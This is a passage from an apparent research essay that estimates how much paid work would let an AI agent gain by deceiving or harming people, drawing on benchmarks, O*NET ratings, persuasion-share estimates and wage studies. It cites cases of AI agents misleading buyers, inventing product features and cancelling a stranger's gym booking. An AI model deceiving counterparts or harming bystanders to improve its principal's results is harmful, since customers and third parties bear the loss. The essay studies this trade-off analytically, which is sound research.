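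A narrower definition of feasibility could exclude persuasion almost entirely. Wang and colleagues selected five skills as feasible for automation: data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. They estimate that these skills affect 71.9 per cent of daily tasks in computer-based occupations. None of the five is selling or negotiating, although an agent can use writing to mislead a customer.

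### GDPval's choice of sectors

GDPval is tied more directly to economic output. Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, they chose the predominantly digital occupations with the largest total pay, usually five. An occupation counted as predominantly digital if at least 60 per cent of its tasks were digital, with tasks weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations together earn $3 trillion a year, a little over a quarter of the US wage bill.

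Starting with sectors captures some of the capital income that wages miss. Real estate qualifies because it generates large rents, so GDPval includes concierges and rental clerks, even though they don't earn much. But a sector's size affects only which occupations are included. GDPval has 30 tasks for every occupation, so a plain average across tasks gives concierges as much weight as software developers.

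The list in OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) includes plenty of work in which deception might help. At least eight of its 44 occupations involve selling or supervising people who sell, including estate agents, securities sales agents and wholesale representatives. It omits insurance sales agents, claims adjusters and bookkeeping clerks. Of the four occupations in the example, only sales managers and registered nurses are on the list. Giving those two equal weight would give an affected share of 26 per cent but leave out the occupation in which deception helps most often.

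GDPval's tasks are a bigger obstacle than its occupations. GDPval leaves out work that involves communication between people, and each task is a single request with no later exchange. An estate agent's task might be to prepare a brochure, but not to persuade a hesitant buyer over the phone. A researcher who coded GDPval's tasks would therefore probably find that deception improves performance less often than it does in the occupations they come from. The graders are also experts in the same occupation, not buyers who might believe a false claim.

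OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes a later version, GDPval v2, as an internal test of long workflows from real projects in sectors such as consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) dates the models' launch to November 17, 2026. Long projects could include more steps where a client accepts or rejects something, but outsiders can't classify the tasks because the test is internal.

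*Joules-to-GDP* (2026), by a different group, extends GDPval with 83 tasks in 36 more occupations, including purchasing managers, for a combined total of 80 occupations. The new tasks take a median of 4.0 hours, compared with 2.34 for GDPval's public tasks. The added tasks aren't a GDP-weighted sample, so averaging over them would not give a share of the economy either.

Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* that it is a mistake to build a general benchmark on shares of GDP or on O\*NET. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors that can profit greatly from the most capable models. Their benchmark covers 11 fields, including chip design, law and quantitative trading, and deliberately omits government, real estate and insurance.

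This is reasonable for their purpose of tracking the best models. It is also relevant to how much pressure developers will feel. If Kan and colleagues are right about revenue, a developer could lose every insurance agency as a customer with little effect on its income. But agencies that bought honest agents would still lose sales to their rivals, and households would still buy policies from those rivals. Revenue weights suit a question about what developers will build, while wage weights are closer to a question about how much of the economy deception could affect. The claim about the first trillion dollars is also an analyst firm's forecast, which makes it much less certain than an employment survey.

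### Share affected and total cost

All these weights so far give a share of work, which does not distinguish a task on which honesty costs 5 per cent from one on which it costs 50. To get the total cost of restraint, let W be a task's share of the total weight, and let l be its proportional loss, which is C divided by what an unconstrained agent would achieve. Then

D = sum of W × l over all tasks

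This is the earlier formula, p × c, with a separate loss for every task.

In the four-occupation example, suppose restraint reduces the value of the claims adjusters' affected tasks by 30 per cent and that of the other three occupations' affected tasks by 5 per cent. The total loss is then 1.3 per cent of the four occupations' combined wage bill.

| Occupation | Affected wage bill | Loss on affected tasks | Cost |
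|---|---|---|---|
| Sales managers | $52.4 billion | 5% | $2.6 billion |
| Claims adjusters | $15.7 billion | 30% | $4.7 billion |
| Registered nurses | $6.9 billion | 5% | $0.3 billion |
| Fast food and counter workers | $6.3 billion | 5% | $0.3 billion |

Claims adjusters account for less than a fifth of the affected work but 59 per cent of the cost. If a new way of checking settlements cut their loss from 30 to 5 per cent, the cost would roughly halve but the affected share would stay at 13.5 per cent, so publishing only the share would hide the improvement.

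Deception can win sales for one firm by taking them from another, so the $8 billion total does not measure the output society loses when agents are honest. Suppose two insurance agencies sell 1,000 policies each, and 200 customers switch from one to the other because its new agent hides exclusions. The agencies still sell 2,000 policies between them, but those 200 customers have worse cover than they think.

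The honest agency may still go out of business. If each policy brings in $100 and the agency has fixed costs of $85,000, it made a profit of $15,000 with 1,000 policies but loses $5,000 with 800. Both agencies would have survived if the rival had also stayed honest, and each would have kept about 1,000 customers if both had lied equally well.

Forbidding deception or harm does sometimes reduce output. If an investigator's agent can't pose as a customer, a seller of counterfeit medicines may stay in business, and nobody else gains anything worthwhile. A researcher should therefore record, for each affected task, whether the forbidden tactic creates value or only takes it from someone else. Both kinds of gain count in full in the dispute about competition, because a firm can go bankrupt from losing either, but only newly created value counts in an estimate of what honest agents would cost the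 economy.

### When one task decides the return on many others

Adding up W × l also assumes that a loss on one task affects only that task's value, which is false in selling. An insurance agent may spend 95 per cent of its effort finding customers, comparing policies and preparing quotes, and 5 per cent on the conversation in which the customer decides. Economists call such tasks complements, because the return on each depends on how well the others go.

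Suppose an insurance agency's AI agent prepares 400 quotes a month. An unconstrained agent turns 25 per cent of them into sales and a constrained one 20 per cent, so the agency sells 80 policies instead of 100. The formula multiplies the closing conversation's 5 per cent weight by its 20 per cent loss to get a total loss of 1 per cent, but the agency's revenue falls by 20 per cent. If each sale brings in $100 and the quotes cost $6,000 a month to prepare, profit falls from $4,000 to $2,000.

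O\*NET's importance ratings correct for very little of this. Workers may well rate closing a sale 5 and paperwork 3, but that raises the weight of closing a sale relative to paperwork by only two thirds, and in this example it would have to rise twentyfold.

Complementarity can also reduce the economic value of deception. If the insurer will accept only 80 new policies a month from this agency, the extra 20 sales from deception add no revenue, and an honest agent would earn the agency just as much. A customer who catches the agent in a lie about floods may also take her car insurance elsewhere, so the agency can lose income from work the agent did honestly.

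A researcher could instead code whole workflows, such as the sale of an insurance policy from first enquiry to signature, and estimate how much the final result falls when the agent avoids deception and harm. Each workflow's weight would be the total pay for the tasks in it. If each separate task were given the value of the whole sale, the weights would add up to several times the size of the economy. Simulations of an entire business, such as the vending machine experiments, already measure results at this level, but so far they have not included an honest agent for comparison.

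### How much the choice of weights changes the answer

The Agent Delegability Index provides some evidence that the first step has little effect on the results. When Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño weighted every task in an occupation equally, the share of the world's working time that agents could at least partly take over rose only from 35.2 to 38.6 per cent. They conclude that the choice of model matters more than any choice of weights.

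Their unweighted count of task statements, however, gives 50.0 per cent. This differs from the published figure by 14.8 points, nearly as much as the 16-point gap between their two models. Most of the difference comes from weighting by employment, because much of the world works in farming, crafts and manual labour, which have few delegable tasks. Weighting by importance and frequency accounts for the remaining 3.4 points.

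Those ratings have little effect on delegability scores because tasks within an occupation tend to be similarly delegable. Thirteen of the 433 occupational groups in the index, including payroll clerks, score 100 per cent, and another 16 score zero. No set of weights can change these scores, because every task in the group has the same label.

The profitability of deception probably varies more within jobs than between them. An insurance agent, for example, both persuades customers and maintains records. Suppose an occupation has 20 task statements, and deception or harm could raise performance on four of them. With equal weights, the affected share is 20 per cent. Weighting each task by its importance multiplied by its frequency can raise or lower that share. If the four affected tasks have an importance of 5 and a frequency of 6, and the rest have 3 for both, the share is 45 per cent. If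 the affected tasks are important but rare (importance 5, frequency 2) and the rest are routine (importance 3, frequency 5), it is 14 per cent.

These changes may cancel out across many occupations. In the four-occupation example, weighting tasks by their ratings raises the affected share for sales managers and claims adjusters but lowers it for nurses and fast food workers. The total by wage bill is 13.5 per cent with the ratings and 12.8 per cent with equal task weights. The changes would not cancel out if tasks that involve persuading somebody were usually more frequent or more important than the rest of the job. Researchers could settle this with O\*NET's ratings once they had coded the tasks.

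The value of the deals is likely to make a much larger difference, but no comparable database covers it. Suppose the decisions in the sales managers' affected tasks are worth ten times what the managers are paid to make them, while every other task is worth the wages paid for it. The affected share for the four occupations then rises from 13.5 to 52 per cent, with the same codes, employment and pay.

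## What existing estimates say about the share of work affected

Nobody appears to have published a direct estimate of the share of paid work in which deception or harm would raise an AI agent's performance. The closest studies addressed other questions. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño measured how much of each O\*NET task an agent could carry out, and *Who Delegates to AI?* measured which tasks people already write agent instructions for. La Malfa and colleagues classed 0.1 per cent of their scenarios as manipulative, but they had asked for risks, not for cases in which lying would help.

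People built the remaining measures for other purposes, such as estimating how much of the economy consists of persuasion, which jobs put workers under pressure to act against their conscience, and how well immoral work pays. All of these measures include some work in which honesty doesn't reduce performance and leave out some in which it reduces performance a lot.

### Persuasion as a share of employment

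The economists Deirdre McCloskey and Arjo Klamer made the best-known estimate of persuasion in a 1995 article, *One Quarter of GDP is Persuasion*. They took a government table of American employment by occupation and guessed how much of each job consists of persuading people. An occupation could have a weight of 1, 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25, and any occupation they didn't list counted as zero. The persuasion share is then

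(sum of weight × employment) / total employment

Antioch, an official at the Australian Treasury, reproduced their figures for 1993 and later updated them. The 1993 figures are grouped by weight below.

| Weight | Largest occupations | Workers (millions) | Workers × weight (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Social, recreational and religious workers; lawyers and judges | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.75 | Managers; sales staff except cashiers; teachers | 34.6 | 26.0 |
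| 0.5 | Some health workers; adjusters and investigators; police | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.25 | Natural scientists; legal assistants | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0 | Everyone else | 75.7 | 0 |
| Total | | 119.3 | 31.3 |

Dividing 31.3 million by 119.3 million gives 26 per cent. Antioch used the same weights and got 29 per cent for 2003 and 30 per cent for 2009.

Some of that growth comes from changes in the official job categories. The 1993 list had 100,000 actors and directors, all with a weight of 1. The nearest 2003 category also included artists, musicians and singers, for a total of 2.1 million people, again with a weight of 1. Without the extra 2 million, the 2003 figure would be 27.7 per cent, so this change accounts for about half of the apparent rise since 1993. Antioch warns that the 2003 figures are more comparable with those for 2009 than with those for 1993.

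The weights given to occupations affect the estimates much more than the year does. In *Hayekian Liberalism Expressed in Speech Made Us Rich and Free*, McCloskey describes reading down a list of about 250 occupations and making "a guess based on common sense" about each. Antioch also had to guess, and gave tax preparers a weight of 0.25 when they first appeared as a separate category.

Most of the 1993 total depends on the weight of 0.75, which is a guess. If managers, sales staff, teachers and the rest of that group spend half their time persuading people instead of three quarters, the total falls from 26 to 19 per cent. Reducing the weight to 0.25 for managers alone lowers the total to 20 per cent. The weights of zero are also guesses. If everyone in that group spends 5 per cent of their time on persuasion, the total rises to 29 per cent.

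McCloskey's later calculation, for 2005, gave lower weights to teachers, police and health workers and came to about 25 per cent. The 1990s weights would have given 28.4 per cent. McCloskey adds that measuring the share by wage bill instead of employment would raise it considerably, because managers are well paid.

Estimating persuasion's share of GDP requires further guesses. Antioch multiplies the 30 per cent of employment by labour's share of national income, about 60 per cent, to get 18 per cent of GDP. He then assumes that a fifth to a quarter of capital income also comes from persuasion, which adds 8 to 10 points. He suggests the true share may be closer to 30 per cent, since national accounts may not fully reflect the value of brands and trademarks. McCloskey also estimated the share from industry output, guessing for example that persuasion makes up 80 per cent of the output of company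 management and 20 per cent of that of real estate rental and leasing. That method gave only about 17 per cent of GDP for 2004.

### Why persuasion is a poor substitute for profitable deception

Even an exact measure of persuasion would include much work in which lying gains the principal nothing. McCloskey argues that a speech therapist would be worth much less if she could only pass on information and not persuade. But persuading a child not to be ashamed of a stutter seldom requires a lie, and neither does persuading a class to revise for an exam. In Antioch's figures for 2009, teachers, counsellors, and social, recreational and religious workers account for 18 per cent of all persuasion. Lawyers, public relations specialists, sales staff, financial and management advisers, and claims adjusters account for 19 per cent.

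The measure also includes people who listen to persuasion. McCloskey counts at least 90 per cent of a judge's working time because judges are an audience for persuasion when they aren't persuading others. She counts half of a loan officer's time for a similar reason. An agent that assesses loan applications for a bank may need to detect lies, but it rarely needs to deceive anyone.

The estimates give no weight to many tasks in which deception is profitable. Car mechanics are a standard example of experts who can sell unnecessary work, yet the 1993 list includes only their supervisors. Antioch's list for 2009 has no category for debt collectors and leaves out physicians, surgeons and dentists, although their patients often can't tell whether they needed a treatment. McCloskey gives property appraisers a zero because in an honest economy nobody can talk them into a different valuation. But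 an appraisal firm might win more business from mortgage brokers by overvaluing houses, and it could do so by putting a false number on a form, without persuading anyone in conversation.

Harm needs persuasion even less. The agent that cancelled a stranger's gym reservation didn't have to talk to her.

McCloskey compares the persuasion figure with an estimate of transaction costs by the economists John Wallis and Douglass North. They counted spending on negotiating and enforcing contracts, which rose from a quarter of American national income in 1870 to more than half in 1970. Another drawback of this measure for studying deception is that it includes much of what people spend to protect themselves from dishonesty, such as spending on police. A country that hired more auditors to prevent fraud would have higher transaction costs and perhaps fewer tasks in which fraud was worthwhile.

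It is hard to say whether the 30 per cent estimate is too high or too low. It probably overstates the share of work in which lying to a counterpart helps, because so much of it comes from teaching, management and health care. But it is not an upper limit, because it leaves out mechanics, doctors and appraisers.

### O\*NET's Moral Values item

O\*NET once published a rating, called Moral Values, that seems closer to the question. It scored occupations from 1 to 5 on how far workers are "never pressured to do things that go against their sense of right and wrong". A 5 meant that the job never put a typical worker under such pressure.

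*The Compensation of Conscience* (Chin, Zahran and Fremstad, 2024) used the item to study pay. The scores below are from O\*NET release 12.0. Chin and colleagues averaged them where necessary to fit the 485 occupations in their data.

| Occupation | Moral Values score |
|---|---|
| Network systems and data analysts | 1.88 |
| Lawyers | 2.12 |
| Public relations specialists | 2.37 |
| Social workers | 2.50 |
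| Construction and building inspectors | 2.75 |
| Telemarketers | 2.87 |
| Bill and account collectors | 2.87 |
| Clergy | 2.87 |
| Average | 3.72 |
| Data entry keyers | 4.75 |

Several of these scores fit what the experiments and the theory suggest. Lawyers, public relations specialists, telemarketers and debt collectors deal with people they might gain by misleading, and data entry keyers usually don't. But network analysts and network administrators share the lowest score, and clergy have the same score as telemarketers. Perhaps the raters imagined a network administrator whose employer orders him to read colleagues' emails, or a priest who disagrees with his church. The ratings may also be unreliable.

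The scores appear to come from a small panel, although Chin and colleagues understand them to come from people working in each occupation, as most of O\*NET's task ratings do. The 25 lowest scores are all multiples of one sixteenth, allowing for rounding, as one would expect if the same eight or sixteen people had rated every occupation and O\*NET had averaged their answers. Surveys of workers, with different numbers of respondents in each occupation, would produce more varied decimals. If a panel did produce the scores, the one for network administration reflects what a few outsiders imagined about the job, much as coders have to imagine the workplace behind a task statement.

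The Moral Values item probably comes from a system for careers advice. The University of Minnesota's *Occupational Reinforcer Patterns* (1986) rated jobs on 21 features that might satisfy a worker, including Moral Values, pay, variety and job security. Counsellors compared these ratings with a client's priorities to predict whether the client would like the job. McCloy, Waugh and colleagues (1999) then produced similar ratings for O\*NET in *Determining the Occupational Reinforcer Patterns for O\*NET Occupational Units*.

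O\*NET no longer seems to publish a separate Moral Values score. *Second Generation Occupational Value Profiles for the O\*NET System* (Rounds, Armstrong and colleagues, June 2008) describes how experts rated occupations again, this time on six broad values such as Achievement and Independence. O\*NET's *Work Values*, the guide to the resulting file, lists 8,766 rows, or nine for each of 974 occupations. Six hold scores for the broad values and three record which values scored highest, so none is left for Moral Values. O\*NET's *Browse by Work Values* still lists Moral Values as one of three needs behind the broad value Relationships. The other two are Co-workers and Social Service, so an occupation could score well on Relationships because co-workers are friendly.

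Even a new and reliable set of Moral Values ratings would not show where deception would help. A pacifist engineer may feel pressure to design a missile, which troubles her conscience but involves no lie. A building inspector may feel pressure from a builder to approve a dangerous wall, but the inspector's principal is the city, which wants a safe wall. In both cases, the item records pressure where deceiving a counterpart would not help the principal. It also misses deception that workers consider normal, since someone like Zach, the packaging machine salesman, might say that nobody had ever asked him to do anything wrong.

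Turning the scores into a share of work would require a cut-off, and the scale does not provide one. Eight of the 485 occupations (1.6 per cent) score 2.5 or less, and at least 25 (5.2 per cent) score 2.88 or less. These are shares of occupation titles, not of work, and the list divides factory work very finely, so tyre builders and shoe machine operators each count as much as lawyers.

### What immoral work pays

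Employers who profit from conduct that troubles their staff may have to pay them extra for it. Adam Smith made this argument about disreputable trades in 1776, and economists call the extra pay a compensating differential. Chin and colleagues tested the argument with a survey that has followed the same Americans since 1997, so they could compare one person's pay across different jobs. They found higher pay in occupations that demand more moral compromise, and the difference appeared to grow with education and age.

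Following the same people removes some sources of error, such as the possibility that lawyers earn more because they were better students, but not all of them. People choose when to change jobs, and someone may move to a law firm just as her career is taking off for other reasons. The Moral Values score is also the same for everyone in an occupation, so a lawyer who drafts wills counts as having compromised as much as one who defends polluters.

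Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, found a similar premium in Switzerland. They asked 177 students to rate how moral or immoral industries were, then compared the ratings with wages from a national labour survey, controlling for workers' age, sex, experience and other characteristics. Industries rated one standard deviation more immoral paid 14.8 per cent more per hour.

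The researchers had chosen those industries themselves and worried that they might have unconsciously picked ones that supported their theory, so they had research assistants who didn't know the study's purpose choose another 50. With this second set, the premium was 7.4 per cent using students' ratings and 9.1 per cent using ratings from a broader sample of 303 people. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the student figure runs from 2.0 to 12.9 per cent, so the premium is probably real but its size is uncertain.

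Schneider and colleagues also ran a laboratory labour market in which participants competed to work as advisers, telling a client which of ten options to choose. In the neutral version, the adviser had to recommend one of the nine options that rewarded the client and added to a donation for malaria treatment. In the immoral version, the adviser had to recommend the only option that paid the client nothing and reduced the donation, and claim it was the best. Both versions took the same effort, but wages were persistently higher in the immoral one.

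This experiment shows most clearly why a pay premium can't measure the gain from deception. The employers were computer programs that offered the same wages for both jobs, so dishonest advice was worth no more to them than honest advice. Pay for dishonest advice rose only because fewer people were willing to give it. A premium in the real economy could likewise reflect only workers' reluctance.

The Swiss ratings also apply to entire industries, so a cleaner in a tobacco factory counts as doing immoral work, but an agent at a respected insurance company who hides a policy's flood exclusion does not. Schneider and colleagues say they do not study immoral activities inside ordinary firms, which would include most of the tasks at issue here.

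In the laboratory, the people who had earlier shown the least concern about lying were the most likely to take the dishonest job. If the same happens outside the laboratory, the workers who could report the most misconduct are those least troubled by it, and measures based on workers' consciences will miss some of the tasks where deception helps. An AI agent with no reluctance to deceive would not ask for extra pay to do it. A firm that now avoids a dishonest tactic because willing staff are expensive might find it profitable with agents, so the share of tasks affected could be higher for agents than for people.

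### Surveys of ethical pressure and records of fraud

Some employers and ethics organisations ask staff whether they have felt pressure to break ethical standards. Even if everyone answered truthfully, these surveys would measure the share of people who felt pressure, not the share of work affected. For example, if 20 per cent of employees reported pressure, the share of all work affected would be 2 per cent if the pressure applied to a tenth of their work, and 10 per cent if it applied to half.

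Employees can also face pressure to deceive when deception would not profit the firm, or feel none when it would. A manager who is behind on a target may press staff to falsify a safety report that goes to the manager's own superiors, which deceives the firm and gains it nothing. An employee whose honest sales pitch loses customers every day may feel no pressure because neither she nor her manager has ever thought of misleading anyone. Answers also depend on how the question is worded, since "pressure" could mean a direct order or a demanding quota.

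Records of fraud by department would be useful only if they separated fraud for the firm from fraud against it. An accounts clerk who pays invoices to an imaginary supplier is stealing from the firm. Such a case is evidence of weak controls in the accounts department, but it doesn't show whether an agent working faithfully for the firm would gain by deceiving its customers. Recorded cases also depend on detection, and deception is often most profitable where detection is least likely, so a department with no recorded cases may be honest or may just have avoided detection.

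### A cautious range

None of these measures gives the share of work affected, but the persuasion figures can at least show what different assumptions imply. Let S be the share of working time that goes on persuasion. Let f be the fraction of that time in which a forbidden tactic would raise the principal's payoff by at least 5 per cent, and r the same fraction for all other work. The affected share is then

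S × f + (1 − S) × r

The values of f and r below are judgements, because no study has measured either.

| Assumption | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Work counted as persuasion (S) | 5.7% | 30% |
| Fraction of persuasion affected (f) | 25% | 50% |
| Fraction of other work affected (r) | 0% | 10% |
| Share of all work affected | 1.4% | 22% |

The low case counts only the occupations in Antioch's 2009 list that most obviously deal with outsiders whose interests differ from the principal's: lawyers, public relations specialists, sales staff, financial and management advisers, and claims adjusters. It excludes three quarters of their persuasion, on the assumption that checks, penalties or repeated dealings leave nothing worth gaining from a forbidden tactic in those cases. It also counts none of the work of managers, doctors and mechanics as affected, which almost certainly understates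 how much of their work is affected.

The high case includes everyone on Antioch's list and assumes that a forbidden tactic would improve results in half of their persuasion. It also adds a tenth of all other work to allow for needless repairs, false valuations and harm that doesn't involve persuasion. That tenth accounts for 7 of the 22 percentage points, but it has less evidence behind it than any other part of the calculation.

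Both cases depend on some further assumptions:

- The constrained agent must follow a strict honesty rule as well as the law. A standard that required only obedience to the law would lower both figures.
- Losses from complaints, penalties and departing customers count if they occur within a year.
- The persuasion weights are correct as shares of working time, and the American mix of jobs hasn't changed much since 2009.
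- Every hour of work counts equally. Weighting by the wage bill would probably raise the high figure, because it includes so many managers.
- The figures cover all the work that people do, including physical work that a software agent can't. The share could be higher or lower among tasks that agents are able to take over.

The two ends of the range, roughly 1 and 22 per cent, come from different assumptions, not from repeated measurements of the same thing. The range is therefore not a confidence interval, and there is no good reason to treat its middle as the most likely value. The true share could also lie outside it. If a forbidden tactic helped in three quarters of persuasion work instead of half, the high case would be about 30 per cent. If it helped in only a tenth of the low case's persuasion work, the total would be 0.6 per cent.

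Nearly everyone would agree that a telemarketer can sometimes gain by lying. The range is wide mainly because it's unclear how often managers, health workers and people with no obvious persuasive role can also gain by lying, and they do most of the paid work. This suggests that a direct study would need to measure how often lying could help in those jobs.

### Why 30 per cent times 6.3 per cent is not an estimate

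One shortcut for estimating the total performance lost to restraint is to multiply the persuasion share by the sales gain in El and Zou's experiment. There, a model trained on audience feedback gained 6.3 per cent in simulated sales while its pitches became slightly more misleading. With a persuasion share of 30 per cent, the estimate is about 1.9 per cent.

The experiment's 6.3 per cent figure is the model's gain from all its training, not only from misleading pitches, so it doesn't measure how much honesty lowers performance. It can still illustrate scale. If honesty lowered every persuader's performance by about 6 per cent and didn't affect anyone else's, performance across the economy would fall by about 2 per cent.

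Other figures from the experiments are no less defensible, and they give very different answers.

| Figure multiplied by 30 per cent | What it represents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | Generous estimate of the points Llama gained from extra misleading pitches | 0.1% |
| 6.3 | Llama's whole gain, in percentage points | 1.9% |
| 12.6 | The same gain as a proportion of the 50 per cent expected without training | 3.8% |
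| 60 | Sales lost by an honest listing whose rival has one invented feature | 18% |

The last row uses the online market simulated by Yang and colleagues. When one listing had a single invented feature, shoppers running on Gemma chose it 80 per cent of the time. An honest seller facing that listing would make 20 sales in every 100. If it also invented a feature, it would make about 50, so staying honest would reduce its sales by 60 per cent. The test ended at the purchase, before anyone could complain, so 60 per cent is surely too high for most trades.

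All four results also apply a figure from sales to every other kind of persuasion. Managers and teachers account for about two fifths of the persuasion in Antioch's 2009 total, but neither experiment tested anything like a manager talking to staff or a teacher talking to a class.
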